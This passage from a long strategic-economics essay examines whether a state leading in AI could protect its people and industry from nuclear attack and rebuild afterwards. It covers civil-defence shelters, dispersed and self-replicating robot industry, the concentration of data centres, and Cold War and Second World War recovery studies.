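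Finland counted its shelters after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and found 50,500, with room for 4.8 million people. That is 80 to 85 percent of the population, according to Havtil's *Preparedness in their blood*. Finnish law requires shelters in buildings with more than 1,200 square metres of floor space. Many have everyday uses, which helps pay for their upkeep. One, blasted out of the rock under Helsinki, is a swimming hall that can hold 3,800 people in an emergency.

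Finland and Switzerland show that a rich society can shelter most of its people without advanced robots. But Finland allows 72 hours to prepare its shelters, and Switzerland allows five days to clear and furnish them. If an attack came without warning, many would still be in use as bicycle storage or swimming pools.

### What robots would change

Adding shelters to new buildings, as Switzerland does, would take decades to protect American cities. As a faster alternative, Oak Ridge National Laboratory studied a grid of concrete tunnels, with bunks along the walls, under the streets of a 65-square-kilometre section of Detroit. Nobody there would be more than about ten minutes' walk from shelter. The engineers put the cost at $400–500 per person in 1965, or about $4,000–5,000 today if it had risen with consumer prices.

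For 340 million Americans, that would come to $1.4–1.7 trillion. If labour makes up half the cost, and materials and equipment the other half, robots that cut labour costs by 80 percent would lower the price to $2,400–3,000 per person. If automated factories also halved the cost of concrete, doors and ventilation, the price would fall to about $1,400–1,750 per person, or some $480–600 billion for the whole country. These are guesses about robots that do not yet exist in the necessary numbers, and tunnelling through wet ground or around old pipes could cost much more.

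Even the original price, spread over ten years, would take only about a fifth of the present defence budget. Robots might therefore matter more for speed than for cost. The Swiss shelters would form a tunnel about 1,200 km long if placed end to end, according to the Swiss National Museum's *Shelters a Swiss phenomenon* (2022). The United States would need about 45,000 km to have the same length per person. If each machine dug 15 metres a day, 2,000 of them could dig that in about four years.

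### What robots would not change

A land-based missile arrives within 30 minutes of launch, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner. Sensors have to detect it and officials have to sound the alarm before anyone starts the ten-minute walk to shelter. AI could speed up the alarm and direct people to the least crowded entrance, but it could not help people who walk slowly, such as hospital patients, move faster. The Oak Ridge design has airlocks so that people can keep entering after the first explosions, and connected tunnels so that separated families can reunite underground. The tunnels could also carry a blast wave through the system if one section broke open, so they would need blast doors at regular intervals.

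Fire would also threaten people who had survived the blast. If a shelter closed its air intakes, carbon dioxide would reach 5 percent in three to six hours. Body heat could make the shelter intolerable within one to three hours, or in less than an hour if its concrete walls were already warm. But after a 1944 raid on Brunswick, Germany, firefighters used a corridor of water spray to reach more than 20,000 people trapped in bunkers and found them all alive. Oak Ridge suggested several widely spaced air intakes, or enough stored oxygen and cooling water to stay sealed for many hours. Robots could install either, but engineers still had little evidence about where usable air would remain in a large fire.

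People may then have to stay inside for weeks. In Oak Ridge's heat experiments, volunteers in a hot, humid room lost nearly four litres of water a day through evaporation, so each person could need more than 50 litres of drinking water for two weeks. A rival with a surviving submarine might also wait to fire again until people had begun to come out. Shelters also don't solve the problem of feeding people over the following year.

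Robots also cannot make people take civil defence seriously in peacetime. An Oak Ridge researcher who interviewed officials in a city of 400,000 found that civil defence ranked well below unemployment and other local problems. A government could build the tunnels anyway, but it would need residents to practise using them and to respond to an alarm at three in the morning.

### How shelters look to the other side

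A state that evacuated its cities before making a demand would appear to be preparing for war, as would one that suddenly began building shelters during a crisis. In another part of the report reproduced by Atomic Archive, the Office of Technology Assessment wrote that Soviet leaders might leave people in the cities even if they planned to strike first, for fear that an evacuation would increase the risk of an American attack.

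Defenders of civil defence reply that permanent shelters built in peacetime give no such signal. Chester and colleagues wanted to evacuate American cities only once and then build shelters that people could reach after a missile launch. In the next crisis, people could stay at work and the economy would keep running.

The Swiss shelters support this reply, since they have existed for decades without making anyone think Switzerland was about to attack, but Switzerland has no nuclear weapons. If a nuclear-armed state dug 45,000 km of tunnels in four years while building missile defences, it would worry its rival long before any crisis, and the rival would have time to enlarge its own arsenal.

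Once the shelters existed, the AI leader would also have to decide when to fill them. Sending people underground before issuing its demand would protect nearly everyone, but the rival would see the streets emptying. Waiting for a launch would avoid warning the rival, but some people would still be outside when the warheads arrived.

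## Dispersed and self-replicating industry

Shelters protect people but leave factories, power stations and data centres exposed. Premise 3 is that an AI leader could protect these by dispersing them and having the surviving sites rebuild the rest.

Countervalue targeting works because much of a modern economy's output comes from a few places, which is why the first 100 warheads in McNamara's tables destroyed half of Soviet industry. Companies cluster their plants to be near workers, suppliers, ports and power lines. If robots replaced the workers, a company could build a plant far from any town, in a desert or a disused mine, though the plant would still need materials and electricity.

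### How many sites an arsenal can cover

Suppose a country divides its output equally among n sites, far enough apart that one warhead can destroy only one of them. If M warheads arrive, they destroy M/n of the output. To lose no more than a fraction f, the country needs M/f sites. Limiting the loss to 1 percent takes 4,000 sites if 40 warheads arrive and 40,000 if 400 arrive.

The contiguous United States has room for about 34,000 sites spaced 15 km apart. By the rule Brown used for shelters, a one-megaton warhead wrecks ordinary buildings within about 5 km, so a warhead aimed midway between two neighboring sites would wreck neither.

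Real sites differ in size, and a rival would aim at the largest. City populations roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the second-largest city is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is one-third the size of the largest, and so on. The table shows how much output 40 warheads would destroy if industrial sites were all the same size and if their sizes followed Zipf's law.

| Number of sites | Loss with equal sites | Loss under Zipf's law |
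|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 57% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 44% |

Adding small sites does little good while the largest ones still dominate. The AI leader would have to limit the size of its biggest plants, which are often its most efficient.

Large sites also make missile defence less effective. If defences stopped 90 percent of the 40 warheads, the rival could aim ten at each of the four largest sites. Each of these sites would then have a 65 percent chance of being hit by at least one warhead. An economy with 1,000 sites that followed Zipf's law would lose an average of 18 percent of its output, compared with at most 0.4 percent if the sites were equal.

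Dispersal does make terminal defence impractical, but it does not hinder orbiting interceptors, which attack missiles during launch, wherever the warheads are going.

All these calculations count destroyed sites, but factories also depend on one another. If every factory needs a part that only five sites make, five warheads can stop production everywhere once stocks run out. The M/f rule therefore applies to each essential industry separately. To lose no more than a tenth of its transformer production to 40 warheads, a country would need 400 transformer plants of equal output, however widely it had dispersed its other industries.

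### Self-replication and closure

A self-replicating industrial system is a set of machines that can build a working copy of itself. Its closure is the share of its own parts that it can make. A system with 100 percent closure needs only raw materials and energy from outside, while one with lower closure has to import the remaining parts.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-replication in the late 1940s. His imaginary machine had a constructor that could build anything described on a tape, a copier that could duplicate the tape, and a controller that ran the two in order. The constructor built a new machine from the tape's description, and the copier then gave the new machine a copy of the tape. Von Neumann placed his machine in a store of ready-made parts, so he did not have to explain where they came from.

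A 1980 NASA summer study designed a factory that would start as a 100-tonne "seed" on the Moon, mine the soil and copy itself in about a year. The designers thought it could make 90 to 96 percent of its own parts by mass, and they expected to ship the rest from Earth, including microchips and precision bearings. At 96 percent, each new factory would need four tonnes of imports, so a 40-tonne stockpile would be enough for ten. But the imported parts were the hardest to make, and the other 96 tonnes of each factory would be useless without them.

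Later writers have applied the idea to whole economies. "The Industrial Explosion" (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes three stages. AI systems would first direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories would then replace the workers and copy themselves about once a year, and eventually microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. In Wiblin and Harris's interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), Shulman argues that once robots do the work, growth depends on how quickly the machine economy can copy all its components. Because some complex organisms reproduce within days, he thinks a doubling every few months could be a conservative estimate.

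In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, tried to calculate the rate from official tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017. He modelled an economy in which robots and computers replaced all the workers, and used von Neumann's method to find the fastest rate at which it could expand. Output doubled roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. A longer version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, explains how the tables can be used to trace steel back to iron ore, coal and electricity, and machinery back to steel, electronics and plastics.

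Binder's automated economy has complete closure because it needs nothing from the rest of the economy, though any single site within it could have very low closure. Splitting 402 industries among thousands of specialised plants would be efficient, but every plant would depend on many others and on the roads between them. The alternative is many small industrial districts that each make nearly everything they need. These districts could survive alone, but each would need its own versions of machines that are normally economical only at a large scale.

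If the AI leader did grow by copying sites instead of enlarging them, a fixed number of warheads could destroy a smaller share of its economy each year. An economy of 1,000 equal sites that doubled every year would have 4,000 after two years, and the share that 40 warheads could destroy would fall from 4 percent to 1 percent. The rival would have to double its deliverable warheads every year to keep that share at 4 percent.

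### Robots and automated factories in late 2026

Nothing close to a dispersed, self-replicating industry exists yet. Binder wrote in August 2026 that robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and that language models could run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. The economy still had few autonomous robots, and the machine tools needed to build more were scarce.

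Robot hardware is already fairly cheap. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour employee would pay for itself in six weeks. That assumes the robot can do the whole job, which current models usually cannot.

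Since 2001, the Japanese company Fanuc has operated plants where robots assemble other robots, unattended for up to 30 days. But people still maintain these plants, and other companies supply much of what goes into the robots, so the plants are far from able to reproduce themselves without outside help.

Binder expects that if AI able to do any human job arrived tomorrow, the economy's output would still take several years to double, because there would be so few robots at first. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Robot production might reach tens of millions of units within a few years. He thinks a few tasks that still required people would not slow this growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

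That argument is stronger in peacetime than after a nuclear attack. The people who did the remaining task might be dead or sheltering from fallout, so the AI leader would have to automate nearly everything before the war to keep the surviving factories running.

### Dispersal in wartime and the Cold War

Germany dispersed its aircraft industry under attack. In February 1944, Allied bombers hit plants that made about 90 percent of German aircraft and damaged or destroyed three-quarters of their buildings, but many of the machine tools survived. Germany had already begun to move some production, and now planned to split 27 large airframe complexes into more than 700 smaller plants, some in forests and tunnels. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's postwar study, Germany accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, up from 15,596 in 1942.

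Dispersal explains only part of the rise in German aircraft production. Germany also switched from bombers to smaller fighters, lengthened working hours and used forced labour on a huge scale. The scattered plants needed more managers, more tools and far more transport, and production fell when bombing disrupted the railways that carried parts between them. Fuel still came from a few large synthetic-oil plants. Production of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tonnes in April 1944 to about 5,000 in September, leaving many of the new aircraft without fuel.

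The Soviet Union moved its factories instead of scattering them. After the German invasion in June 1941, it sent some 1,500 industrial enterprises east by rail in about five months, along with millions of people. Workers sometimes restarted machines before their new building had a roof. Aircraft production fell from about 2,300 in September to about 630 in November, when German troops were approaching Moscow, but recovered to some 25,000 for all of 1942. The evacuation kept the country in the war, but output collapsed when the country most needed weapons. The Soviet Union had time to evacuate because an army takes weeks to cross a country. An AI leader facing a missile attack would not have that time, so it would have to move its machines before a crisis.

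American officials tried to disperse industry in peacetime. In August 1951 President Truman announced a policy of encouraging new defence plants to locate at least about ten miles from likely targets. The government relied mainly on advice and faster tax write-offs for new construction, and did not order existing factories to move. Politicians from older industrial regions worried about losing jobs, which made stronger measures difficult to pass. The policy's direct cost and its effect were both modest. Many companies did leave city centres in the 1950s, but mostly because suburban land was cheaper and new roads made the suburbs easy to reach.

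The hydrogen bomb then made the policy outdated. The largest American test of 1954 was about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A bomb's blast damage radius grows with the cube root of its power, so the 1954 bomb could wreck buildings ten times as far away, and ten miles no longer looked safe. Most warheads today are much less powerful, which makes dispersal more useful than it was in the late 1950s.

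Kaysen (1954), in *The Vulnerability of the United States to Enemy Attack*, gives a reason to think that moderate dispersal need not be expensive. He noted that in steel, oil refining, electric power and rayon, unit production costs fell as plants grew to a certain size, then stayed level over a wide range of larger sizes. A company could therefore replace one very large plant with several medium-sized ones at little extra cost per unit of output. Kaysen also proposed compulsory insurance against war damage, with higher premiums in likely target areas, which would have given companies a financial reason to build elsewhere.

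### What would stay concentrated

Kaysen's observation does not help much with advanced computer chips. A leading chip plant costs $20 billion or more. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and it depends on a single Dutch supplier, ASML, for its lithography machines. The plants need extremely clean air, steady power and precisely aligned equipment, so a blast too weak to knock down the walls could probably still stop production for months. If the United States were the AI leader, some of these plants would also lie outside its defences.

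However, chips are small and last for years, so the leader could stockpile them in many places even if it could not disperse the plants that make them. NASA's lunar designers planned to import their chips for much the same reason. How long a stockpile would last depends on how fast the leader tries to expand its surviving economy.

Large power transformers are harder to store. They can weigh several hundred tonnes, manufacturers build most of them to order, and American buyers have recently waited two to four years for delivery. The United States has about 130 oil refineries, with around half their capacity on the Gulf Coast. Ports have to be near deep water, and the neighbouring ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach handle nearly a third of American container trade.

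Solar panels and batteries could replace some of this equipment and are easy to scatter. Binder estimates that, at today's costs, an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double, so the more dispersed energy system would also expand more slowly.

AI computing is one of the most concentrated industries. Epoch AI, a research institute that uses satellite images and building permits to track data centres, listed 99 AI sites in late November 2026, most of them American, with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts for computing equipment. It estimates that these sites hold 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a range from 30 to 79 percent.

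| Data centre | Capacity (megawatts) | Computing power (equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 |

These five sites have 28 percent of the capacity in the database. Epoch usually counts buildings less than 10 km apart as one data centre, so a single large warhead could destroy most or all of any one site.

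Competition is pushing companies towards even larger sites. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, and notes that larger sites make it easier to train more capable models. Writers from the US Naval War College, in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, list plans for an 11-gigawatt campus in Texas and another in Utah with its own nine-gigawatt power station and gas pipeline. They warn that such campuses concentrate enormous economic and military value in a few fixed places.

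They also report that companies plan to build 67 percent of new American data centres in rural areas, where energy is cheaper. That separates computers from people, so a rival with few warheads left would have to choose between them. If it had 40 and used them all on the 40 largest data centres, it would have none left for cities.

Running a trained AI model does not require such huge sites. Arnold (2026), an analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF, counted 831 sites where data centres of all kinds were under construction in September 2025. They totalled more than 23 gigawatts, an average of roughly 28 megawatts each. Microsoft has also linked campuses in Georgia and Wisconsin to train models across both. An AI leader could probably run its robots from hundreds of medium-sized data centres, even if it trained its best models in a few enormous ones.

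### Attacks on data centres

Physical attacks on data centres became a regular part of war in 2026. In March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third in Bahrain damaged its infrastructure, as Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported. The attacks cut power and triggered fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. In July, Iran struck Amazon's Bahrain site again and said it did so because the company supported American military intelligence. By August, Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centres in the region, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026).

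Ukraine did the same to Russia in October, when its drones disabled three data centres belonging to the internet company Yandex and disrupted email, payments and navigation across the country. Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* adds that the sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, whose American-designed chips Russia will struggle to replace. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports that drones also knocked out parts of the country's largest data centre, a 63-megawatt site in Kaluga. Colossus 2 has about 20 times that capacity.

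An insurance executive quoted by Egypt Independent said little could be done to harden data centres against bombs and drones. Operators rely instead on copies elsewhere. Most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf resumed work by restoring backups in other regions, but in September the company concluded that it could not recover data stored only at two of the damaged sites.

Those customers could still find working computers elsewhere. If a nuclear attack destroyed the hundred largest AI sites at once, copies of the models would almost certainly survive, but computers to run them would be scarce. The 2026 attacks also show that destroying a data centre does not always take a nuclear weapon. A rival that could smuggle drones into the AI leader's country might use them on data centres and save its warheads for other targets.

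### Dispersing during a race

Dispersal reduces output more in a fast-growing economy, because even a small delay compounds. Suppose an AI leader ends a five-year race with 1,000 industrial sites. If it builds wherever growth is fastest, the sites' sizes follow Zipf's law and output doubles every 12 months. Making all the sites the same size is safer but slows growth. The table shows the leader's output as a multiple of the starting level, before and after an attack in which 40 warheads arrive.

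| Choice | Output after five years | Output left after the attack | Chance of attack at which dispersal pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated, doubling every 12 months | 32 | 13.7 | |
| Dispersed, doubling every 13 months | 24.5 | 23.5 | 43% |
| Dispersed, doubling every 15 months | 16 | 15.4 | 91% |
| Dispersed, doubling every 24 months | 5.7 | 5.4 | Never |

The last column compares average output. If dispersal adds one month to the doubling time, it gives higher average output only when the chance of attack is above 43 percent. If it adds three months, an attack has to be almost certain. The comparison leaves out bottlenecks, which would increase the concentrated economy's losses, and it gives no extra weight to avoiding disaster. Even so, a leader that expected to deter an attack would have little economic reason to accept much slower growth.

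The rival's growth adds to the pressure. Binder points out that when economies double every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. If the leader slowed to doubling every two years while the rival kept doubling every year, the rival would catch up in four years. He also expects competition to make countries and companies reinvest most of what they produce, which would leave little for precautions.

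Private companies have even less reason to disperse, because they would bear only a small part of the national loss from a nuclear war. War in the Gulf has raised insurance costs and made some investors hesitate, but an American company choosing between sites in Texas and Ohio thinks mainly about electricity and building time. A government could limit the size of new sites if it were willing to slow down its own companies.

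The AI leader might do better to expand its industry quickly first and disperse it later. If output doubled every year, three-quarters of its industrial capacity would be less than two years old. A rule that all new plants had to be small and far apart could therefore disperse most of the economy within two years, without moving any old factories. In an interview published by Forethought, Binder argues that people in a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure, which would also make it easier to abandon badly placed plants.

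But the remaining quarter could include the old chip plants, ports and transformer factories that the new sites depended on. The rival could also watch the change by satellite and would have up to two years to respond before most of the leader's industry was out of reach.

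## How fast an economy could be rebuilt

Dispersal can leave the AI leader with more of its industry after an attack, but premise 3 also requires the surviving sites to replace the rest. How long that takes depends on how much survives, how fast it can grow and whether people have enough to live on in the meantime. American researchers studied these questions from the 1950s to the 1980s.

### The race to viability

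Winter (1963), in *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War*, a study for RAND, asked when the resources left by a nuclear war could support the survivors permanently. He called an economy viable if, without outside help, it could supply its workers well enough to keep them working, meet the government's fixed demands and replace equipment as it wore out. Hill (1987), in *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery*, a survey of this research, gives Winter's condition for just breaking even:

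L × f(K/L) = cL + dK + R

The left side is output, which is the number of workers, L, times what each produces. Output per worker rises with capital (factories and equipment) per worker, K/L. On the right, c is what each worker and their family must consume, d is the fraction of capital that wears out each year, and R is what the government needs for purposes such as defence.

An economy with more capital than this can grow, but one with less can still recover if people can live off stocks of food and other essentials while it uses its factories to build more. Winter described this as a race between rebuilding capital and running out of supplies.

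Suppose a country needs 100 factories to break even and 60 survive. If the number of factories can grow by 40 percent a year while stocks last, it reaches 100 in about 18 months. If the stocks run out after a year, the country has only 84. It must then cut rations, which weakens its workers, or stop replacing equipment, and either choice lowers output further. If only 30 factories had survived, the country would have needed stocks for more than three and a half years.

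Automation could make this race much easier to win. An economy that had grown 32-fold before the war could lose nine-tenths of its output and still produce about three times as much as it did before that growth. But high total output would not guarantee that survivors had enough food. Winter warned that his simple model would give overoptimistic results because the surviving assets would not match what people needed.

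### Why the early models were optimistic

The simplest model of recovery is compound growth, in which the economy grows by a fixed percentage each year. An economy that lost half its output would have to double once to recover, and one that lost 99 percent would have to double about six and a half times. Ayres (1965), in *Environmental Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a Hudson Institute report, doubted that real economies grew like this for long and compared two alternatives. One treats the economy as a wounded animal, which heals fastest when it is most badly hurt. The other treats it as a network, like a power grid or pipeline system, in which damage at a few junctions can stop the whole system and repairing them restores it.

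The compound-interest and healing models differ most after heavy damage. With compound interest, an economy starting at 10 percent of full output takes almost four times as long to reach 90 percent as one starting at 50 percent. In the healing model, it takes only about 1.4 times as long. The healing model better describes repairs, which are cheaper than new construction and use skills that people already have. The compound-interest model is a better fit when machines have to build new machines.

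Most Cold War models of the American economy after an attack used input-output tables like Binder's, which show what each industry buys from the others. In 1958 Paul Clark of RAND imagined an attack that destroyed the 50 largest American metropolitan areas, with a third of the population and more than half of manufacturing. As Hill recounts, Clark estimated that output in the first year would be 56 percent of its pre-attack level. After ten years it would reach 89 percent if consumption grew as new factories opened, or 128 percent if the government held consumption flat for the first five years. In 1973 Francis Dresch and a colleague expected recovery from heavy attacks to take up to a decade.

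These results depended on optimistic assumptions. The models treated all the plants in an industry as interchangeable and left out the difficulty of moving goods between regions. They also assumed that people would still trust their money, respect property and have a reason to go to work.

Later modellers tried to include those things, and their results were much worse. In a 1980 model by David Peterson and colleagues, an attack that destroyed a tenth of everything cut output by a tenth, and then growth resumed. After an attack that destroyed half, people lost confidence in the future and worked less, and the economy stagnated at a third of what its surviving resources could have produced. When the modellers held confidence at its normal level, growth returned. They put the tipping point between 25 and 50 percent destruction, but they had only qualitative evidence for how people would react,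 so the range is unreliable.

A fully automated economy could avoid this spiral because robots' work does not depend on morale, but a partly automated one could still suffer it if essential workers stayed home.

### The arithmetic of automated regrowth

If a fraction f of capacity survives and output doubles every T years, the time needed to regain the old level is

T × log₂(1/f)

| Capacity surviving | Doubling every year | Growing 10% a year | Growing 3% a year |
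|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 weeks | 1.1 years | 3.6 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 7.3 years | 23 years |
| 10% | 3.3 years | 24 years | 78 years |
| 1% | 6.6 years | 48 years | 156 years |

Rich countries usually grow by 3 percent a year or less, and very few countries have sustained 10 percent for long. Binder estimates that an economy in which machines do all the work would double in size roughly every year. If he is right, automation would shorten recovery from a lifetime to a single presidential term or less.

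The formula assumes that the country can reinvest as large a share of its output as before. But survivors need as much food and heating as they did before the attack. Suppose these essentials took 5 percent of output before the attack, and the economy then shrinks to a tenth of its size while nearly everyone survives in shelters. Essentials would now take half of output, and recovery would take 4 years instead of 3.3. If they had taken 9 percent before the attack, recovery would take almost 6 years. At 10 percent, nothing would be left to invest, and the economy would never recover without stockpiles. The more people the shelters save, the larger the surplus or stockpiles the AI leader needs.

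Regaining its old level of output would not restore the leader's old position either. Suppose the leader's economy is four times as large as the next country's, both double every year, and only the leader is attacked. If the attack leaves the leader with a tenth of its capacity, its economy falls to 40 percent of the other country's. It would regain its former output in 3.3 years, but by then the other economy would have grown tenfold. The leader would not catch up as long as both kept growing at the same rate.

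### When one input is missing

The formula must be applied to each essential input separately. If none of an input's capacity survives, f is zero and the formula gives no finite answer. A country that has lost all its plants for making an input must import it, do without it or rebuild the industry from nothing.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 equal industrial sites survive, all the chip plants are destroyed, and the country has enough chips in storage to equip 300 new sites. The number of sites doubles each year, reaching 400 after two years, and then growth stops because the stored chips have run out. If the country can build a chip plant in four years, growth resumes then, and recovery takes 5.3 years instead of the 3.3 it would take without a chip shortage. If it cannot build one, the economy stays at 40 percent of its old size until the chips in its existing machines begin to fail, and then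 it shrinks.

The damage from a missing input depends on whether factories can operate without it. In 1965 the analysts J. Wright and B. Smith, whose work Hill summarises, modelled an attack that left 82 percent of American industrial capacity standing. When they required every industry to use the same inputs as in peacetime, the economy produced nothing. When they dropped the requirement for inputs they thought each industry could do without, 78 percent of the surviving capacity could operate.

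An AI system that knew thousands of production processes might greatly speed up rebuilding by quickly finding substitutes for missing inputs and redesigning products around whatever was available. Wright and Smith had to guess which inputs were dispensable, but a country leading in AI could test substitutes in real factories before a war.

The missing input may also be cheap. Analysts of the aluminium industry noticed that the standard input-output tables left out supplies such as refractory brick, which lines furnaces and resists heat. Bernard Sobin modelled how many survivors the economy could support and found that investing $295 million in four kinds of food processing would raise the number from 151 million to 200 million. Such a bottleneck is easy to remove if somebody finds it in time, but a rival could look for the same weak points.

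Some plants would need repairs even if no warhead came near them, because a sudden shutdown can damage blast furnaces, aluminium smelters and oil refineries. A plant that planners counted as surviving might therefore be unable to restart.

### Recovery from the Second World War

In *Economic Recovery* (1965), Hirshleifer expected a period of privation after a nuclear war but saw no grounds in the historical record for pessimism about eventual recovery.

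Japan provides some of the best evidence. During the Second World War, American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities and burned about half the built-up area of a typical one. Davis and Weinstein (*Bones, Bombs and Break Points*, 2001) compared about 300 cities before and after the war and found that the bombed ones regained their pre-war share of the population within 15 to 20 years. Even Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb immediately killed more than a fifth of the residents, returned to its pre-war growth trend. Takeda and Yamagishi (*The economic dynamics of city structure*, 2024) found that Hiroshima's internal layout recovered within five years, which they attribute mainly to the advantages people and businesses gain from being near one another. Their model also allows an outcome in which the city centre does not recover.

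These findings are about where people lived, and they don't show how quickly a whole country can recover. If a war halved the population of every city, each would keep the same share of the urban population. Japan's bombed cities could also draw on the rest of the country for food, builders and trains, since about 80 percent of the cities in the study escaped almost untouched. In the cities that had casualties, deaths averaged only about 1 percent of the population. Most of the missing residents had fled and could come back.

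Germany's experience shows how much recovery depends on government. Its cities were bombed before the country was divided, but only those in the West recovered as Japan's had, according to research described in Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*. Even in the West, the economy stagnated for three years. The occupying powers kept prices close to their 1936 levels although the country had a large surplus of money. Factories had little reason to sell at those prices and workers had little reason to earn money that bought almost nothing, so people turned to barter. In June 1948 the authorities issued a new currency, lifted many of the controls and changed the tax system, and production rose sharply. Hill notes that other Allied restrictions had also held the economy back, so the reforms may not account for the whole increase.

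Both countries had outside help. The United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan, including about $1.4 billion for West Germany, and sent Japan about $2 billion in aid. These sums were small compared with the countries' output, but they paid for food, fuel and raw materials that the countries could not produce at home. Davis and Weinstein calculate that Japan's own reconstruction subsidies added less than one percentage point to the post-war population growth of the worst-damaged cities, which ranged from 55 to 96 percent. Their calculation excludes foreign aid.

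An AI leader might need imports even more than money. If it had lost its chip plants, a few shiploads of chips and lithography machines from an undamaged country could restart its growth. But other governments might need the chips for their own use, or might refuse to help a state that had brought on a nuclear war by threatening its rival. Hill complained that the American recovery studies had hardly considered foreign trade, although much of the world might escape direct attack.

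The wartime evidence applies less well the more warheads arrive. If four hit a country of 340 million people, hundreds of undamaged cities could help the survivors, much as other cities did in Japan. No modern country has recovered from anything like 100 warheads hitting within an hour. An attack of that size could destroy most of the largest cities, along with the ports, hospitals and government offices that relief normally depends on, while fallout kept repair crews away.

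### What the Office of Technology Assessment found

In a 1979 report reproduced by Atomic Archive, the Office of Technology Assessment considered a large Soviet attack on American military and economic targets. It judged that even a few million survivors could sustain a fairly modern economy in favourable circumstances. With so many people dead, medicines would probably be the only essential goods to run desperately short at first. Enough equipment would probably survive too, and people could scavenge raw materials from the ruins.

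The analysts thought organisation would be the greatest difficulty. People would hesitate to go to work if their homes might be looted while they were away. Employers would struggle to pay them, because barter is inefficient and a ration system would require a stronger government than the country was likely to have. Officials would have trouble finding out what had survived, because anyone who reported food or fuel might have it confiscated. Regions might issue their own money, or even break away and fight one another.

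Like Winter, the analysts said the country would have to restore production before its stocks ran out. If it failed, falling consumption would reduce production, which would reduce consumption again, and the economy might fall to a medieval level. They did not estimate how likely this was or how long a successful recovery would take.

Studies reached clearer conclusions about smaller attacks. After a strike on American military forces alone, according to Atomic Archive's chapter on counterforce, the economy's survival would not be in doubt and its capacity for growth would be at worst slightly impaired. But destroying 73 percent of Soviet oil refining, in a case reproduced on Atomic Archive, would set that economy back by many years. So recovery time can't be estimated well from total damage without knowing which industries were hit.

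### What machines could not replace

AI could ease some of the problems these analysts worried about. Automated warehouses record their stock, so officials would not have to rely on frightened owners to report it. In 1964 Dresch proposed a master schedule for the American economy after an attack, with 509 regional institutions supplying the information. Four years later he abandoned the idea as too unwieldy for urgent decisions. Planning software that could communicate with most of the surviving machines would have a much better chance of making such a schedule work.

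Software is the easiest thing to restore, as long as there are computers to run it. Designs, land records and bank balances can also be copied in advance. Practical know-how is harder to save because much of it exists only in the habits of experienced workers. But a country that had already trained robots to do those jobs would have most of it stored digitally.

A backup cannot settle who has the right to give the machines orders. If the president were dead and two regional governments claimed the same power stations, accurate records would not make either government give up its claim. People would also have to believe that new money would keep its value and that court rulings would stand, and many might not believe this after their own government had risked the war. Fully automated factories could run without these people's cooperation, but people might still reject the authority of whoever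 controlled the factories.

If the United States lost a fifth of its people, 68 million Americans would die. At a growth rate of 1 percent a year, which is faster than the population has grown recently, the country would take 22 years to regain its former numbers, but that growth would not replace the people whom families had lost.

Economic measures of recovery hide this loss. If output returned to its old level with a fifth of the population missing, output per person would be 25 percent higher than before the war, and the survivors would look richer. Some of the Cold War studies have the same flaw. In 1967 three analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses concluded that the survivors of an attack that killed 90 million Americans would have a standard of living comparable to that of the late 1950s. Hill counts this among the favourable results. Ayres went further and, for his study,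 defined the harm done by an attack in terms of the time needed to repair it. On that definition, almost any attack would look tolerable if the economy could double in a year.

Herman Kahn's table of post-war states listed deaths and years of recovery separately, which is a better way to judge the AI leader's position. Rapid regrowth could cut recovery time from decades to a few years, but only defences, shelters and distance from the targets can reduce deaths. A country that lost a fifth of its people and rebuilt every factory within four years would still have suffered the share of deaths that American planners in the late 1960s believed would deter Moscow.

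## Targeting an enemy's recovery

If an AI leader could rebuild its economy within a few years, a rival would have good reason to choose nuclear targets that would slow the leader's reconstruction after the war. This is called counter-recovery targeting. It is the main form of "aiming differently", which according to premise 5 cannot restore the damage.

An attack on cities as such has the simpler aim of killing the people in them. In 1956 the US Strategic Air Command planned the "systematic destruction" of urban and industrial targets in the Soviet bloc and explicitly targeted "population" in every city, according to UNIAN's *U.S. declassifies list of Cold War nuclear targets in USSR*. An attack on war production is meant to stop the enemy from fighting, so an ammunition plant matters more than a cement works. A planner who wanted to hinder recovery would put the cement works first, because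 survivors need cement long after the fighting ends. All three kinds of attack would kill many of the same people, since most industry is in or near cities.

### How recovery became an American target

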